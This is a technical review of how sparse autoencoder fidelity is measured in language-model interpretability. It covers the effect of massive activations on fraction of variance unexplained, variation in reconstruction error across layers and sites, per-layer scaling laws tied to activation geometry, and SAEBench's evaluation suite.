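Let $v_1$ be the direction of PC1, with length one, and let $e_i = x_i - \hat{x}_i$ be the SAE's error on token $i$. Each error has a part along $v_1$ and a perpendicular part $e_i^{\perp}$. By Pythagoras,

$$\sum_i \lVert e_i \rVert^2 = \sum_i (v_1^{\top} e_i)^2 + \sum_i \lVert e_i^{\perp} \rVert^2 .$$

The denominator of FVU splits in the same way. If it is $V$ in total, then $w_1 V$ lies along PC1 and $(1-w_1)V$ lies outside it. Dividing each part of the error by its own part of the variance gives two separate scores, and the total is their weighted average:

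$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}} .$$

Content FVU is the share of the variance outside PC1 that the SAE fails to reproduce. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term is negligible and

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1} .$$

Here is an invented example with two subject models.

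| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of variance, $w_1$ | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Total FVU | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Variance explained | 99.4% | 94% |
| Content FVU | 0.006/0.03 = 0.20 | 0.06/0.30 = 0.20 |

Total FVU is ten times lower in model C, but both SAEs leave a fifth of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the subject models.

### One recipe on ten models

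Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan trained SAEs on ten language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, for *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Every SAE was a TopK autoencoder with $k = 64$ and an expansion factor of 4, trained on the residual stream after the middle layer. They used 5 million training tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in passages of at most 128 tokens. The fidelity scores below were measured on 200,000 held-out tokens and averaged over three or five training runs per model. They cover every model except Llama-3.1-70B.

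| Subject model | $w_1$ | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
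| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

Total FVU varies by a factor of 180 across the nine models, and content FVU by a factor of three. Qwen-2.5-7B, with 99.96% of variance explained, has the lowest total FVU but the highest content FVU. Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B resemble the invented pair. Gemma's total FVU is nearly eight times Pythia's, but its content FVU is slightly lower.

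The approximation $1/(1-w_1)$ matches the measured ratios to within 0.2% because error along PC1 makes up less than 0.3% of the total error in these SAEs. The ratio therefore depends almost entirely on the activations, and $w_1$ is enough to convert one score into the other without retraining.

SAEs with a content FVU of 0.2 or 0.3 can still have learned structure outside PC1. Delisle and Tan compared them with a principal component analysis baseline that kept the 64 largest coefficients outside PC1 for each token. The baseline left 21% to 64% of the content variance unexplained, and the SAE left less in every model.

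### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations from which they had subtracted the mean and the PC1 component (the component along $v_1$). When splicing, they added the mean and the exact PC1 component back, so the subject model still received the signal it uses for attention sinks.

Content FVU fell in all nine models, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others. Delta loss also fell, by 44% in Qwen (from 0.115 to 0.065 nats per token) and by 0.6% to 10.6% in the others. Part of the gain comes from using an extra number, because these SAEs have the PC1 coefficient in addition to 64 active latents. With 63 active latents plus the coefficient, the improvement in content FVU shrank by a fifth to a third in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and hardly at all in Qwen.

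The standard SAEs evidently use many of their active latents to represent PC1. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 latents active on the longest activations pointed partly along PC1. On ordinary tokens the number was about three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen, which helps explain why Qwen gained most.

It seems odd that an SAE would use so many latents for one direction when a single latent pointing along $v_1$ would do. TopK training gives it no reason to prefer the single latent. Take a direction $u$ perpendicular to $v_1$ and two latents with directions

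$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v_1 \pm \sin\theta\, u .$$

If each has strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the $u$ parts cancel and the sum is $a v_1$. This works for any $u$ and any angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, so different training runs can learn different latents. Removing one latent of the pair stops the cancellation and damages the reconstruction, so both look very important in ablation tests. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in a second training run. After training without PC1, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

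The pair's strengths sum to $a/\cos\theta$, while a single aligned latent has strength $a$, so an L1 penalty favours the single latent. ReLU autoencoders with that penalty had match rates of 95% to 100% among their top 50 latents in the eight models that Delisle and Tan tested this way. But the penalty doesn't fix the fidelity score. In GPT-2, adding it to a TopK autoencoder made the important latents reproducible but left total and content FVU almost unchanged.

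### Released dictionaries

The gap between total and content FVU is much smaller in most published SAEs. Delisle and Tan evaluated several suites on WikiText, following each suite's conventions for which tokens to include and whether to normalise.

| Suite | Subject model | SAEs tested | Content ÷ total, median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 set | GPT-2 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
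| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 24 | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 12 | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | Qwen3-8B-Base | 6 | 98.8 | 4.0–220 |

Within Gemma Scope, the ratio depends on the layer, not the SAE. The four SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B differ in width and L0, but all have a ratio of 1.246. At layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B the ratio is 1.555, so even in this suite total FVU can understate content error by about a third.

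Llama Scope, like Gemma Scope, leaves out special tokens, including the start marker, which often carries the massive activations. Gemma Scope 2 also leaves them out, but its ratio of 2.1 implies that PC1 still holds about half the variance, so dropping special tokens is not always enough to keep one direction from dominating.

### Normalisation, whitening and filtering

Gao and colleagues, who built OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, rescaled every activation to length one, which has a large effect on the score. For one of these SAEs, Delisle and Tan found a content-to-total ratio of 1.03 when they computed FVU on the rescaled activations and 10.9 when they converted the same reconstructions back to the original units.

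Normalising only during training doesn't have this effect. When Delisle and Tan trained their own GPT-2 SAEs on normalised activations and scored them in the original units, the ratio stayed at about 31. A paper that reports FVU has to specify the units of the error as well as the SAE's preprocessing.

Whitening is a stronger kind of rescaling. It rescales the activations along each principal component until all the components have roughly equal variance, so PC1 no longer dominates the training loss. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced content FVU from 0.323 to 0.196 and the loss after splicing from 2.505 to 2.465 nats. But total FVU, measured in the original units, rose to 2.4 times its value without whitening. Choosing between these two SAEs by total FVU would therefore favor the one that does more damage to the subject model. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, whitening changed content FVU by less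 than 2%, so the Qwen result may not be typical.

A third approach is to discard tokens with very long activations. Qwen-Scope did this in training but didn't specify the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. At layers 7 and 18, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the tokens, or roughly one per 128-token passage. For the layer-18 SAE with $k = 50$, discarding them reduced content FVU from 20.8 to 0.34 but raised total FVU from 0.23 to 0.33. Total FVU rose because the discarded tokens supplied nearly all the variance in the denominator.

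The content FVU of 20.8 also shows how poorly an SAE can reconstruct tokens that were missing from its training data. Similarly, when Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without the longest activations, those SAEs matched the standard ones on tokens below the cutoff but had a total FVU of 3.5 on all tokens, much worse than predicting the mean.

In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) found a related failure in Qwen3-8B. A standard BatchTopK autoencoder and two variants that choose latents mainly by direction each explained about 77% of the variance. On the quarter of tokens whose activations had the largest norms, the variants scored 0.33 and 0.25 and the standard autoencoder scored −184, where 1 is perfect. A score that low on a quarter of the tokens is incompatible with a pooled score of 77%, so the two figures must come from different averages or different tokens. The result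 is still evidence that an overall score can hide very poor reconstruction of large-norm activations.

### Dropping the first token

Excluding the first token would solve the problem if massive activations occurred only there. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 and its share of the variance without the first token, on passages of up to 128 tokens.

| Subject model | $w_1$, all tokens | $w_1$, first token dropped |
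|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B start from similar shares, but dropping the first token affects them differently. In Llama, the predicted ratio of content to total FVU falls from about 29 to 1.03. In Qwen, it is still above 300 because other tokens also carry massive activations. An evaluation that drops the first token would therefore make the Llama score roughly accurate but leave the Qwen score inflated, even though it treats both models identically.

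Llama's result also depends on whether the input includes a start marker. Its tokenizer normally puts one at the front, and the massive activations occur there. Without the marker, PC1 still explains 91.3% of the variance after the first token is removed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing all special tokens reduces PC1's share from 76.5% to 14.9%, and never adding the start marker reduces it to 8.8%.

Passage length has a similar effect, because first tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages. Delisle and Tan tested a released Pythia-160M SAE with 32,768 latents on passages of three lengths.

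| Passage length (tokens) | $w_1$ | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

On the longest passages, the same SAE on the same subject model scores five times worse by total FVU but slightly better by content FVU. The nine-model comparison used passages of at most 128 tokens, so it probably overstates how dominant PC1 is in evaluations on long texts, at least for models like Pythia.

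### Should a fidelity score include PC1?

The numbers in this comparison come from one preprint with small training runs. Its SAEs were trained on five million tokens, about a thousandth of what the Gemma Scope SAEs received, and had an expansion factor of only 4. Larger SAEs would have lower content FVUs. In a separate experiment, doubling the width in GPT-2 reduced content FVU from 0.149 to 0.131. These limits affect the content scores much more than the argument about the denominator, because the split of FVU is algebra and $w_1$ doesn't depend on the SAE.

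There is also an argument for keeping PC1 in the score, because the subject model uses it. When Delisle and Tan replaced every activation's PC1 component with its average, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. Doing the same to a random direction hardly changed the loss. An SAE that reproduced the content well but ignored PC1 would have a low content FVU and still badly degrade the model's predictions.

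But the signal can be very simple. In Llama, replacing the PC1 component with its average at that token position left the loss at 2.60, so PC1 supplied little more than whether a token came first. It seems wrong for 97% of a fidelity score to depend on that distinction. In Qwen, the same replacement still raised the loss to 4.44, so PC1 there carries information beyond token position, and an SAE deserves some credit for reproducing it.

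One weakness of content FVU is that removing PC1 leaves the unusual tokens in the data. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the 1.9% of tokens with the largest activation norms account for about a quarter of the standard SAE's content error. On the remaining tokens, the SAE's content FVU is 0.28, compared with 0.32 on all tokens in the same experiment.

The choice between total and content FVU matters most when comparing language models, because whether a model has massive activations depends partly on its design. Sun and colleagues found that a language model trained with explicit bias terms in its attention does not develop them. Results from vision models suggest how much this could affect the scores. DINOv2 has massive activations, and an SAE trained on its activations had a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.34. For a version with extra "register" tokens to absorb those values, Delisle and Tan measured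 a total FVU of 0.43 and a content FVU of 0.44. The second model therefore looks 33 times harder to reconstruct by total FVU, but only about 1.3 times harder by content FVU.

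## How much does fidelity vary between layers and sites of one model?

Changing the layer within one language model can change a fidelity score as much as switching to another model. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, quadrupling an SAE's width at each of three layers reduces its reconstruction error by about 15% to about 27%, depending on the layer. Fidelity also varies by site, but which site scores best depends on the metric.

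### Three sites in one layer

Lieberum and colleagues compared the three sites in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At a given L0, SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs did, although FVU was about the same at all three sites. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for Gemma 3 models, but the figure it cites shows only residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 3 1B.

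Lieberum and colleagues think the gap comes from the transformer's structure. Everything that earlier layers pass to later ones travels through the residual stream, while one MLP or attention block adds only a small part of the total. Suppose the residual stream has a variance of 100 and an MLP output has a variance of 4. SAEs with an FVU of 0.2 at each site would then add squared errors of 20 and 0.8 to the residual stream. Damage to the predictions grows roughly in proportion to squared error, so the residual-stream SAE would do about 25 times as much harm if the two errors lay in equally sensitive directions. A higher delta loss on the residual stream therefore doesn't indicate a worse SAE.

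The results for Qwen3 seem to contradict this. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, at all three sites, with widths of 16K and 65K and target L0 values of 80 and 160. The attention SAEs preserve the model's performance less well than the residual-stream and MLP SAEs, and the same is true for Qwen3-4B. The paper suggests that attention outputs depend more on context, so errors in them have a larger effect downstream.

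The metric may offer a simpler explanation. The paper calls its score delta loss but defines it only in words, as the extent to which the spliced model regains its original performance. If the score is a form of loss recovered, the order of the sites could come from the divisor, which is the loss added by zero-ablating each site. At layer 20 of Pythia-2.8B, zero-ablating the attention output adds only 0.06 nats, so an attention SAE that added just 0.01 nats would recover 83% of the loss. The residual-stream SAE at that layer added far more loss and still recovered 95%. If the Qwen3 score is instead the plain increase in loss, the Qwen3 and Gemma results do disagree.

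The two groups also took "attention output" from different places. The Gemma suites use the attention heads' outputs before the block's final matrix multiplication, and the Qwen3 suite uses the vector after it. An SAE on the heads' outputs has to reconstruct everything the heads computed, including parts that the matrix would shrink or discard.

FVU isn't always similar across sites either. In Qwen3-4B, SAEs explain much of the variance of the residual stream and the attention outputs, but notably less of the MLP outputs in the middle layers. The MLP SAEs still preserve the model's performance better than the attention SAEs do. MLP outputs rank last by variance explained in those layers, while attention outputs rank last by downstream performance.

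### From the first layer to the last

In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the residual stream and on MLP outputs preserve most of the model's performance in the first two layers. They do much worse in layers 2 to 4, then improve gradually up to layer 27, the last. The paper suggests that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes information more strongly. Massive activations could also explain the drop, since they tend to appear suddenly in an early layer and the model relies on them. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation on these SAEs.

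Variance explained stays substantial at nearly every layer and site of Qwen3-1.7B, with no such dip. Doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changes it but generally improves downstream performance. A dominant first principal component could produce this pattern on the residual stream. The paper doesn't mention excluding first tokens or activations with unusually large norms from the variance-explained calculation.

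The exception is the attention output at layer 2, where the 65K SAEs explain relatively little variance at both L0 values. Across the attention layers, the 65K SAEs also preserve performance less consistently than the 16K ones. The paper attributes this to feature splitting, in which a wider SAE breaks one latent into several narrower ones. But the wider SAEs may also have needed more training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as width to the power 0.65, so an SAE four times as wide needs about 2.5 times as many. The Qwen3 paper gives one training-set size, 5 billion tokens, for all its Qwen3-1.7B SAEs.

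Lieberum and colleagues describe the frontiers for the two Gemma 2 models as changing smoothly from layer to layer at all three sites. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, measured reconstruction error for the same suite's residual-stream SAEs at every layer. The error rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle, falls, and then jumps at the last few layers. Allowing more active latents lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, and the curve looks much the same on web text and on Wikipedia.

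Zaher and colleagues divide each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation, then average over the middle 90% of tokens so that a few massive activations don't dominate. A layer whose activations all share a large offset still looks easier to reconstruct by this measure than by FVU.

Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text, and the pattern differs by site. Lieberum and colleagues measured this at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. Error starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it is essentially flat after about 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly, and for the residual stream it levels off more slowly. Evaluating on short passages therefore favours some sites over others.

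### Why depth matters

The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth as each block adds to it. Both Gemma Scope suites rescale each layer by a single number before training, but this doesn't change how the layer's variance is divided among directions. PC1's share of the variance still rises when massive activations appear and falls when they fade, and total FVU changes with it.

For delta loss, it also matters how many layers remain after the splice. Suppose the SAE makes an error $e_\ell$ in the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The next layer keeps that error and adds its own response to it, so for small errors

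$$e_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_{\ell+1})\, e_\ell ,$$

where the matrix $J_{\ell+1}$ describes how the layer's added output changes when its input changes slightly. If each layer lengthened the error by 5%, it would be 2.7 times as long after twenty layers. If each layer shortened it by 5%, about a third would be left. The residual stream also grows in the meantime, which dilutes the error, because the blocks normalise the stream before reading it.

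When an SAE is spliced in near the end of a network, few layers remain to amplify or reduce its error. The Gated autoencoders on Pythia-2.8B suggest that losing the reduction can matter more, since the one at layer 28 of 32 raised the loss more than the one at layer 20 despite having more active latents. Two SAEs can't establish a trend, but they are enough to show that splicing at a later layer isn't always safer.

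Zaher and colleagues propose that the shape of the cloud of activations explains why activation-level error changes with depth. Growth in activation length and the number of remaining layers do not explain this change.

### A scaling law for each layer

Gao and colleagues fitted their formula for SAE error at a single layer of GPT-4. To see whether such a law holds at other layers, Zaher and colleagues collected all 844 released JumpReLU SAEs for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers), and fitted a separate law at each layer. With $E$ for normalised error, $M$ for width and $k$ for L0, the law at layer $\ell$ is

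$$\log E_\ell = a_\ell + b_\ell \log M + c_\ell \log k + g_\ell \log M \log k .$$

At a fixed $k$, this says that error falls as a power of width, $E_\ell \propto M^{-\alpha_\ell}$, with the exponent

$$\alpha_\ell(k) = -(b_\ell + g_\ell \log k).$$

A larger exponent means that extra latents reduce the error more. With an exponent of 0.23, quadrupling the width multiplies the error by $4^{-0.23}$, or 0.73, compared with 0.85 for an exponent of 0.12.

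The exponent relating error to width is safer to compare between layers than the error itself. Doubling the denominator at one layer would halve every error there but leave the exponent unchanged, so comparing exponents avoids most of the problems with denominators.

The exponent also has a weakness. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths (16K and 65K in the 2B model, 16K and 128K in the 9B model), so at those layers it is essentially the slope of a line through two points. At layers 0 and 1 of the 9B model, the wider SAE even has the higher error on web text at an L0 of 50.

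In both models the exponent starts high at the input, falls to a low in the middle layers, and peaks about five-sixths of the way through. There it is within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4 at the same relative depth.

Three layers in each model have enough widths for a fuller law, which adds a floor $B_\ell(k)$ that more latents can't remove:

$$E_\ell(M,k) = A_\ell(k)\, M^{-\alpha_\ell(k)} + B_\ell(k).$$

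If the error has a floor, the simpler law underestimates the exponent. Suppose the removable part of the error falls from 0.10 to 0.058 when the width quadruples, which is an exponent of 0.39. With a floor of 0.10 added, total error falls from 0.20 to 0.158, and the simpler law gives an exponent of 0.17. Zaher and colleagues report a similar pattern for the 2B model. The simple exponent varies from 0.23 to 0.12 across its three well-covered layers, whereas the exponent fitted with a floor stays between 0.38 and 0.40. If the fit with a floor is right, extra latents reduce the removable error at nearly the same rate in all three layers, and the layers differ in the size of the floor.

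### Measuring the shape of activations

A point on a sheet of paper can move in only two directions, although the room around it has three dimensions. Rolling up the sheet makes it curved, but the point still has only two directions to move in. Zaher and colleagues treat a layer's activations as points on a similar surface with many more dimensions, and describe that surface with four numbers estimated from about 50,000 activations per layer.

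- Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a point can move along the surface. The estimate uses the distance from each activation to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. The ratio is typically near 1.65 on a two-dimensional surface and near 1.05 on a twenty-dimensional one.
- Multi-scale curvature compares a small neighbourhood of 30 activations with a larger one of 200. It measures how much more of the variance escapes a flat fit when the neighbourhood widens.
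- Tangent variation measures how much the best flat fit rotates between one activation and its neighbours.
- Heterogeneity measures how much the intrinsic dimension varies from place to place within a neighbourhood.

The reasoning behind these predictors is that an SAE approximates a curved surface with flat pieces. A few active latents can cover only one flat piece, so a surface with more dimensions needs more latents, and greater curvature makes each piece fit less well.

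Zaher and colleagues then used the four numbers to predict the exponent at an L0 of 50. Multi-scale curvature was the best single predictor in both models, accounting for 98% of the variance between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model.

Predictions can easily score high when everything changes smoothly with depth, so they also compared geometry with curves fitted to depth alone. They split the layers into four consecutive blocks and predicted each block from the others, leaving out the layers next to the held-out block so that predictions couldn't be copied from a neighbouring layer. The scores below are $R^2$ values, where 1 is perfect and a negative value means worse than always predicting the average. This comparison uses the two-width slope directly, with errors measured on Wikipedia text.

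| Predictor | 2B, fitted layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, fitted layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, straight line | 0.47 | −1.05 | 0.40 | −1.81 |
| Depth, cubic | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

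The spline fits best but predicts held-out layers poorly, while dimension and curvature together do well on both tests. This is good evidence that the geometric measurements track the exponent, but weaker evidence that they add anything to depth as a predictor. The test puts polynomials at a disadvantage because they extrapolate poorly, and the geometric predictors use a measurement taken at the held-out layer itself. When Zaher and colleagues removed the smooth depth trend with a spline, geometry could not predict the remaining variation, and depth could not predict the variation that geometry left unexplained. The spline had left only 1.5% of the variance in the 2B model and 0.8% in the 9B model, so geometry had little to predict.

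The curvature estimate may also include unstructured variance. Thirty neighbours span at most thirty directions, so a flat fit with about twenty directions captures most of their variance whatever the shape of the cloud, but 200 neighbours can span many more directions. For flat, structureless noise in a space with thousands of dimensions, a twenty-dimensional fit would miss about 17% of the variance among 30 neighbours and about 45% among 200, and this missed variance would be counted as curvature. Some of the estimate's predictive power may therefore come from unstructured variance. Gao and colleagues had already suspected that such variance slows scaling, since SAEs trained on pure Gaussian noise had an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small.

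### Is there a wall?

Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature they could set separately. The surfaces had 4 to 16 dimensions and lay in a 128-dimensional space. On each surface, they trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 32$ and widths from 256 to 4,096.

Dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error remaining at the largest width, curvature alone explained 51% and dimension alone 23%. The error nearly vanished on exactly flat surfaces. These regressions exclude surfaces with six or fewer dimensions, because 32 active latents are enough to cover all the directions those surfaces span. A surface with $d$ dimensions can bend in up to $d(d+1)/2$ further directions, so it spans up to 27 directions in total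 for $d = 6$ and 35 for $d = 7$.

This experiment used a known curvature, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't validate the curvature estimate used on Gemma. In the six Gemma layers with fitted floors, the floor is higher where estimated dimension and curvature are higher. Zaher and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, which seems right given that it comes from three layers in each of two models.

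In an appendix they argue further that curvature leaves an error even with infinitely many latents, as long as only a few can be active. That seems too strong. The infinitely wide autoencoder that Gao and colleagues describe reconstructs every activation with one active latent. More latents also divide the surface into smaller patches, and smaller patches are flatter. If $M$ latents divide a $d$-dimensional surface into patches about $M^{-1/d}$ across, the surface departs from a flat patch by roughly its curvature $\kappa$ times the square of that width, and

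$$E \sim \kappa^2 M^{-4/d} .$$

In this rough formula, dimension sets how fast the error falls and curvature sets its level, as in the artificial surfaces, and the error has no floor. Zaher and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26 at the six Gemma layers, which would give exponents from 0.27 down to 0.15. These resemble the measured exponents, but the formula is too crude for the resemblance to mean much. Still, with the widths available, error that falls this slowly would be hard to distinguish from error that has reached a floor.

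Their conclusion, more cautious than the appendix, describes the wall as a residual that extra width reduces only slowly over the range anyone can train, and leaves the infinite-width limit open. They also don't claim that their exponents describe fully trained SAEs. The 16K SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, those from 32K to 524K on 8 billion, and the million-latent ones on 16 billion, about a quarter of what Gao's convergence rule would require. They argue that this affects the size of the exponents but not their link with geometry. That argument holds only if undertraining affects all layers about equally. If SAEs converge more slowly at highly curved layers, geometry may partly be predicting how close each SAE was to convergence.

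All the real activations in the study come from Gemma 2 residual streams, and all the SAEs trained on them are JumpReLU. The link to geometry has not yet been tested on other model families, sites or SAE designs.

### Layers compared with models

The exponents for the three well-covered layers of Gemma 2 2B differ by up to 0.11. At five-sixths of the depth, the exponents for the two Gemma models and GPT-4 are within about 0.03 of one another, although GPT-4 is a different kind of subject model and its SAEs were TopK. The exponent therefore varies more between layers of Gemma 2 2B than between these three models at matched depth.

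The two Gemma models agree even more closely once curvature is taken into account. A line relating exponent to curvature, fitted only on the 2B model, explains 92.0% of the variance between layers of the 9B model, nearly as much as the 92.9% explained by the best possible line for the 9B model. The models belong to one family and their SAEs to one suite, so this may be close to the best agreement to expect between two models.

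Delta loss shows a similar pattern, but with much less evidence. At an L0 of about 16, the Gated autoencoder at layer 20 of Gemma-7B raised the loss more than the one at layer 12 of Pythia-2.8B but less than the one at Pythia's layer 20. Whether Gemma ranks above or below Pythia therefore depends on which Pythia layer is used.

Fidelity also varies between models. Delisle and Tan found that content FVU varied threefold across nine models, but they used only the middle layer of each, so their results don't show how much of that range a different choice of layer would produce within one model.

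### What counts as the same layer?

To compare two models at "the same layer", a researcher has to decide which layers correspond. The simplest rule is to use the same index, but if the models have different numbers of layers, the same index falls at different relative depths. For their more detailed SAE sweeps, McDougall and colleagues picked four layers at fixed fractions of the depth of each Gemma 3 model.

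| Gemma 3 model | 25% | 50% | 65% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 1B | 7 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| 4B | 9 | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| 12B | 12 | 24 | 31 | 41 |
| 27B | 16 | 31 | 40 | 53 |

Layer 12 is about two-thirds of the way through the smallest model and a quarter of the way through the 12B model. Matching layers by index would compare a late layer of one with an early layer of the other.

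Suites that cover several model sizes more commonly match layers by fraction of depth. Lieberum and colleagues trained their widest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B at layers 5, 12 and 19, and for Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31, which are at nearly the same fractions. The Gemma 2 exponents support this choice, since in both models they are lowest near the middle and highest near five-sixths of the depth.

Matching layers by fractional depth works less well if a change occurs at a fixed layer number rather than a fixed fraction of the model. Layer 3 of Qwen3-1.7B, where performance after splicing is poor, is 11% of the way through the model, which corresponds to about layer 7 of Gemma 3 27B. If the difficult stage always came at layers 2 to 4, matching by fraction would pair Qwen's layer 3 with a Gemma layer well past that stage.

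A third option is to match layers by functional stage. Stages are hard to define in general, but some landmarks are easy to measure. In many models, massive activations appear in one layer and fade in another, which divides the model into early, middle and late parts. This method fails for models without massive activations, and fidelity can still vary within the long middle part.

The Gemma 2 results suggest instead matching layers that have similar curvature and dimension. This would be useful for testing SAE training methods, because it keeps how hard the activations are to reconstruct roughly constant. It is a poor way to compare language models, because if one model's activations are more curved and therefore harder to reconstruct, matching on curvature removes the difference the comparison was meant to find.

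It is better to compare models using whole curves that plot fidelity against fraction of depth at one L0 and one site. Where only a few layers have SAEs, researchers can at least repeat the comparison after shifting which layers are paired by one or two in either direction. If a difference between the models then disappears, it depends on the choice of layers.

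## What does SAEBench rank?

SAEBench ranks autoencoders while holding the language model fixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs for it. For each language model, the SAEs share a layer and site and were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences in score come from the SAE's architecture, width or sparsity, or from noise. The results are good evidence about how those settings affect fidelity, but SAEBench was not designed to show which language model's activations are easier to reconstruct.

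### Eight evaluations on a fixed model

Karvonen and colleagues released a beta version of SAEBench in December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025. The SAEs for version 1.0 cover seven architectures: ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and p-annealing. P-annealing trains a ReLU autoencoder with a penalty that gradually changes from the L1 norm towards a count of active latents. Each architecture comes in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. Architectures that don't control L0 directly could miss their targets, and the paper gives the overall L0 range as 20 to 1,000.

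Each SAE was trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the suite on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents, at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

Several of the eight evaluations use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a list of numbers.

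- Loss recovered is the suite's main fidelity score, with zero ablation as the baseline. It comes from 3,200 passages of 128 tokens, without the special tokens.
- Sparse probing selects the few latents that best distinguish texts with a given property, such as a language or a profession, and trains a probe on those latents alone. The main results use a single latent.
- The absorption score uses the first letters of words. It measures how much of the information that a word starts with S, for example, lies in latents other than the ones that usually represent it.
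- For automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the latent.
- RAVEL tests whether latents can change one fact without changing others. Copying latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the subject model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French.
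- For unlearning, researchers force latents associated with biology texts to negative values. The subject model should then fail questions about dangerous biology but keep over 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biographies in which, for example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Setting the latents most associated with gender to zero should make the probe better at telling the professions apart.
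- For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), researchers zero the latents most relevant to one class, such as dentists. This should harm the probe for dentists more than the probes for other professions.

Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the eight scores into one number, because the scores have different scales and noise levels and any weighting would be arbitrary.

### Fidelity by architecture, width and training

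Among the 65k-width SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the architectures differ clearly in loss recovered when L0 is below 100. BatchTopK recovers the most, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. When L0 is between 100 and 500, the differences shrink, and only p-annealing and ReLU remain clearly behind.

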